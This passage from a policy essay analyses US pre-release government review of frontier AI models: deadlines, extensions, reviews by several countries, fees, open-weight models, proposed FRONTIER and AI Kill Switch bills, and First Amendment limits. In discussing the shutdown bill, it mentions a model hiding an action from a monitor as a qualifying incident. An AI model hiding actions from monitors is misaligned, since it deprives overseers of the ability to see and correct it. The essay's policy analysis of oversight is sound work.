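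In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews were worth between $14 billion and $31 billion to patients and companies together. They converted that sum into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, rather than counting patients who survived. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 years of life, which they called an extreme upper bound. But they counted only drugs that companies later withdrew, so the figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

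Both studies could be right. Faster review may have helped patients overall even if some officials approved drugs too hastily as deadlines approached. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the gains are evidence for hiring staff as much as for setting deadlines. Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter and his co-authors as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

The bunching seems likely to carry over to AI, because officials anywhere may hurry to finish on time, but the sizes of the gains and losses do not. An FDA reviewer mostly examines trials the company has already finished, whereas an AI tester has to run many of the experiments during the 30 days. A bad drug harms the patients who take it, while an AI model can help its user harm strangers.

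### Ways to set the clock

A fixed time limit is the easiest rule to plan around, but it gives every model the same review time, whatever the tests show. It also needs a clear start. Executive Order 14409 sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so a developer could wait for that decision before its 30 days begin.

An extension for cause gives testers more time when they find something. Suppose a flaw would do $100 billion of harm, and on day 7 a strange result raises its probability from 2% to 20%. By the formula above, another 30 days of tests would now be worthwhile. If one review in ten needed that extension on top of a 30-day limit, the average wait would be 33 days. Allowing enough time for the hardest case in every review would make every wait 60 days.

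As Ball saw, cautious officials may keep asking for more tests. To extend a review, they should have to describe the finding in writing, name the tests they still want and say how long those will take. Allowing only one extension, and requiring a senior official to sign it, would keep extensions from becoming routine.

Officials could also pause the clock while the developer answers their questions. If a company takes ten days to supply a version of the model without safeguards, testers with a fixed 30-day limit lose a third of their time. A pause would keep the company from benefiting from its own delay. But officials could abuse pauses by sending a trivial question on day 29. It would help if they published a list of what the developer must hand over at the start and paused the clock only when a listed item was missing.

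Review during training saves the most time, because early tests don't delay the release. In the $1 trillion example, if testers did 20 days' worth of the review before the model was finished, only 10 days of waiting would remain, and the public would save $2 billion. If half the early results no longer applied to the finished model, 20 days would remain. Late training can add abilities or weaken safeguards, so testers would always need some time with the final version. They would also need more staff, and the developer would have to trust them with unfinished research. The government had GPT-5.6 for about a month before its limited release, so companies can evidently accept some early access.

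Small updates call for a lighter review. In the example, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion flaw would not justify even a one-day delay. Delay can also be more harmful for an update than for a new model. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that if the next release contains a security fix, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the old flaw for another month.

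Somebody has to decide which updates are small. David Sacks said after the signing that officials meant the order to cover only meaningful advances in hacking ability, not a change like the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Version numbers are a poor guide because developers choose them. It would be better to run a standard set of automatic tests on every update within a day or two, and start a full review only if the scores rise by more than a set amount.

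Each new version should be compared with the last one that went through a full review. Otherwise a developer could make ten improvements, each too small to trigger a review, and end up with a far more dangerous model that nobody had examined properly.

### Reviews by several countries

If three countries each test a model for 30 days, one after another, the reviews take 90 days, longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's follower lag of 64 days. If the countries test at the same time, the reviews take 30 days.

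The American government seems to want to test new models first. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Politico's sources. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which relays Politico's report, identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

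The companies released all three models on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. The British institute usually tests models before release, but this time the request apparently prevented it from doing so, without delaying the public release. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Missing these tests could be serious, given the British testers' record with GPT-5.6.

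A second review is worth much less if it repeats the first. In the $1 trillion example, 30 days of American tests would leave a 5% chance of missing an existing flaw. If British testers then spent another 30 days on the same kinds of test, they would prevent about $0.9 billion of expected harm at a cost of $3 billion. They would be far more useful if they looked for flaws that the Americans couldn't find or hadn't thought of.

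Two equally good teams that work at the same time and share their findings could discover flaws twice as fast as one. The best review in the example would then last 18 days, shorter than the American one alone. For this to work, the governments would have to agree on who tests what and pass on serious findings immediately.

American officials may have a reason to test a model first. If it can break into American government systems, they will want to repair those systems before anyone else, even an ally, learns how. A short head start would address much of that concern. If the Americans had five days alone with the model and both countries then tested it together for 18 days, testing would delay its release by 23 days, compared with 60 days for two consecutive 30-day reviews.

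## Who should bear the delay

Even a review of the right length costs money, and the officials who run it bear almost none of that cost. Under present American practice, the developer bears it first, because it sells its model late. Smaller developers face a less visible burden, because they plan their launches around a framework that the White House has shown mainly to their larger rivals.

Customers outside the approved group also bear the delay. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says roughly 100 organisations have access and objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Businesses that build services on a frontier model can also lose access to it without warning, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

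If the reviewers clear a flawed model, the people it harms can include some who have never used AI. They don't know in advance that they will be harmed, so they can't lobby for a careful review the way companies lobby for a short one.

### Users abroad

Foreign users bear the burden of American delays but have no vote on them. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources for its report on the British government's study of losing access. Kahn's summary of the report gives no estimate of the cost.

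A short delay probably does little harm to Britain's productivity, because companies can keep using the previous model. The greater danger is to security, because attackers everywhere get the model on the day of its public release, when only the organisations on the American list have had weeks to prepare.

A parliamentary committee warned in July that foreign powers could take away researchers' access to AI, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, says there is a realistic possibility that critical systems get cut off. The British government points to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for British AI. Together they are less than half of what Anthropic spent on short-term computing in one quarter, so they won't replace American models soon. It would be much cheaper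 for Washington to add some allied hospitals and banks to the list of trusted partners.

### When the deadline passes

Any time limit on a review needs a rule for what happens if it runs out before the reviewer has decided. If the developer may then release the model, the public bears the risk of the unfinished review. If the developer must keep waiting, it and its customers bear the delay.

Some American laws let a company proceed if the agency doesn't act in time, and others make it wait. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration, and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency orders a hold. A company that wants to make a new chemical must give the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days' notice, which the agency can extend to 180 for good cause. Before 2016, the company could start production if the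 agency hadn't acted by the deadline. Congress then moved the burden of delay from the public to manufacturers by requiring the company to wait for a decision, however late. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still finish the review.

A drug trial suits the more permissive rule because it starts with few people and the agency can stop it later, whereas a chemical can spread through thousands of products before anyone notices a problem.

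The better rule for AI also depends on how late the reviewer is likely to be. Suppose the deadline arrives before anyone has tested the model. As in the earlier model of review length, releasing it exposes the public to an expected harm of pH, and each extra day of waiting costs c. If the testers would eventually find the flaw, waiting is cheaper as long as

extra days < pH / c

In the earlier example, there is a 2% chance of a flaw that would cause $100 billion of harm, and delay costs $100 million a day, so the limit is 20 days. At those numbers, an agency that usually runs a week late should make developers wait, but one that usually runs two months late should not. If the flaw would cause $1 trillion of harm, the limit is 200 days.

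Each rule also affects how developers and reviewers behave. If the regulator's silence counts as approval, a developer gains by answering questions slowly, and an overloaded reviewer has reason to test only the most worrying models and let the others through. A rule that extends the wait until the regulator decides gives the developer a strong reason to answer quickly, but it also lets a nervous official block a model without ever refusing it.

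De Mooy wants a limit on how long officials can hold a model before it is released. Officials who wanted to hold it longer would have to name the law that allows this and explain their reasons. This is a sensible rule for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because officials can still act if they discover a flaw after release.

As written, Executive Order 14409 is closer to the rule for drug trials, since a developer may move on to its trusted partners once the 30 days are over. But De Mooy points out that after GPT-5.6, outsiders don't know when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends. OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied. A company that fears retaliation will bear the delay whatever the written rule is.

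### What Congress is considering

Three federal proposals from the summer of 2026 cover powerful models, and none appears to require routine approval before release. The broadest is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it on 4 June as a 269-page draft for comment. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes audits of the largest developers every six months and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. De Mooy adds that it includes security testing, but neither account mentions a waiting period.

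Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives, which turns one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it released the model. The biggest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

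On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would make developers keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
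|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident such as loss of control, ten deaths or $100 million in losses |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No set limit |
| Time to answer a developer's challenge | 30 days | 5 days |
| If officials don't answer | The order ends by day 45 | The challenge fails |
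| Largest civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |

When officials are slow to decide a developer's challenge, the FRONTIER Act would put the burden of the delay on the government, while the AI Kill Switch Act would put it on the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can't issue a longer order until he has decided the challenge, and he can't repeat the first order on the same facts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer whose challenge gets no answer has to obey the order while it goes to court.

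The FRONTIER Act's first order and the longer one that follows could still keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. That is longer than any review officials discussed for the executive order, though it would apply only in an emergency.

The fines are small compared with the cost of obeying an order. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so an order to shut down all its models would cost it far more than a fine of $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act adds up to ten years in prison for people who willfully break an order. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on the Attorney General going to court.

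The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might have blocked the export controls on Fable. But officials could try to avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping the technology from foreigners.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) says it is still unclear who could order a shutdown and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the official, but its list of qualifying incidents is broad. Outside a test, a model that hid a single action from a monitor would qualify even if nobody was harmed, although the order would have to be proportionate. State lawmakers have been moving away from kill switches. California's governor vetoed a bill containing one in 2024, and CSIS found that none of the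 newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one.

Congress has been slow to pass AI bills. House committees had approved 11 by 17 September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

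### Ways to move the burden

Developers could fund the reviewers through fees, as drug companies have done since 1992. An agency employing 200 people at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, less than the $129 million in sales that a one-week delay might cost Anthropic by the earlier illustrative estimate. A large developer should be glad to pay if the money shortened its reviews by even a week. A flat fee would be hard on small developers, so charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer.

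An agency funded by fees may come to treat the companies as its clients. Charging the same fee whether a model is approved or refused helps reduce that risk. Refunding the fee for a late decision, as the chemicals law requires, gives the agency a reason to decide on time, but it could also tempt officials to approve a model just to meet the deadline.

The FRONTIER Act would have the biggest developers hire and pay their own verifiers, so a developer could look for a lenient one. The bill's sponsors have tried to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. That gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict, perhaps too strict, since they lose nothing when a good model is late.

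Taxpayers could pay instead, because everybody benefits when reviewers catch a dangerous model. The reviewer would then depend on politicians instead of companies, which causes other problems, as CAISI's stop-work order during the Fable dispute showed. Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that CAISI should set the public standard for frontier models but lacks the money and legal backing to do so.

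Exemptions help small developers and let reviewers concentrate on the companies most likely to build something dangerous. But if an exempt company builds a dangerous model anyway, the public bears the harm, so much depends on how the threshold is defined. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from the audits, though not from the emergency orders. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold is based on a company's AI revenue in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the act might not apply to a new company whose first model was an immediate success. CSIS notes that European law avoids some of these gaps because officials can designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk.

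Limited release during the review reduces the loss but spreads it more widely. The developer earns some money and the chosen organisations can start repairing their software, while everybody else waits. Limited release also takes pressure off the reviewer, because the most influential customers already have the model and stop complaining. De Mooy calls the present list of organisations an "industrial policy without accountability". Officials could publish the criteria for joining the list and accept any hospital or software maintainer that met them. They could also set a date for limited release to end.

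De Mooy would limit officials to five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to get more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would have to choose one and sign it, so they couldn't refuse by doing nothing. They would also have to explain each decision in writing, with security secrets removed. Writing these explanations takes reviewers time, and a careless one might teach attackers how to get round a safeguard. Developers gain most from the explanations, especially small developers that can't send lawyers to Washington to ask what the rules mean.

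A right of appeal gives officials a reason to gather good evidence before they act. Developers currently have no such right under the executive order, which, as Tillipman notes, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. But an appeal is nearly worthless if it takes longer than the delay. A judgment on day 60 doesn't help a developer facing a 30-day hold, except perhaps by setting a better rule for its next model. Big companies can afford to sue for that benefit, but small ones often can't. And if a judge wrongly allows the release of a dangerous model, the public suffers the harm.

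### Whether review favours large firms

David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers while helping their smaller competitors. He wrote that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models.

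Thresholds that exempt small companies answer part of the charge that licensing favours large ones. If complying with a review cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate, while a company with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. An exemption removes that burden from the small company and also gives it time to catch up while a competitor's frontier model is in review. Kahn accepts that big restaurant chains cope better with food-safety rules than small restaurants do, but thinks the public is still better off with the rules.

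Large developers also have the advantage of knowing the rules, which an exemption doesn't remove. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the more than 25 organisations behind the September letter to the White House argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories. A small developer that is growing quickly needs to know what will happen when it crosses the threshold.

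The review can also help a company sell its model. Tillipman expects federal agencies to prefer suppliers that have gone through it, because the agencies' own buyers can't judge how dangerous a model is. She compares the review to FedRAMP, a federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, which began as guidance and soon became, in practice, a requirement for selling them to the government. An exempt developer might therefore avoid the delay but lose government contracts.

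The charge is therefore fair against the secret framework but much weaker against a published rule with sensible thresholds. Any developer, even an exempt one, should also be able to volunteer for review.

### Developers of open-weight models

Most of these remedies work only if a company can release its model gradually. Nobody can safely do that with weights, because if 100 trusted partners had them, a leak from any one would give them to everybody. A developer with its own servers can offer the model there before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A university or nonprofit without servers to spare would have to wait. It would also struggle to pay a fee, since it has no sales to recover the money from.

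Open-weight developers have a good claim to cheap or free reviews. Their claim to automatic release when the deadline passes is poor because nobody can recall the weights, which makes an open-weight model more like the new chemical than the drug trial. The wait should still have a final limit, after which officials must either refuse in writing or allow the release.

Neither bill fully deals with this problem. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a change big enough to need a new risk assessment. But its emergency orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them despite an order.

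The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", so a company that only publishes weights could argue that the bill doesn't cover it. Even if the bill did apply, the company couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models and deal with their particular risks, but Kahn's account of his post includes no details.

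### What the Constitution may require

American courts may settle some of these choices. If an AI model counts as speech, a rule that forbids its release without official permission is a prior restraint, which courts view with great suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films because it lacked safeguards. The Court held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must prove that the film is unlawful. The court must then rule promptly. If these requirements applied to AI, the government could not review a model without a deadline and would have to show that the model was dangerous.

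Mark and Scher (2025), in *GOVERNING AI R&D*, think a licence to release models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They argue that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it protected more, they expect courts to accept an approval system as an administrative restraint with procedures that protect the applicant. They consider administrative law a bigger obstacle, because Congress would have to pass a new statute and agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

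In the nearest precedent, from the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's demand that he get a licence before publishing his encryption program. A federal court agreed that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel later ruled that the licensing system lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, but the court withdrew that opinion, so it isn't binding. Programmers learn from each other by reading source code, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way, which supports Mark and Scher's distinction.

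The government could also argue that a review limited to hacking ability doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards, because it doesn't depend on a model's opinions. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without those safeguards, because the city's rules didn't depend on what the speakers wanted to say. A review of a chatbot's political answers would be much harder to defend.

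The FRONTIER Act would meet part of the stricter standard. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prove his case at the hearing, and his first order would expire. But until he issued a longer order, the developer could go to court only with a constitutional claim. Once he issued one, the developer would have to sue to challenge it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. These limits on court review would be vulnerable if a court decided that releasing a model is like showing a film.
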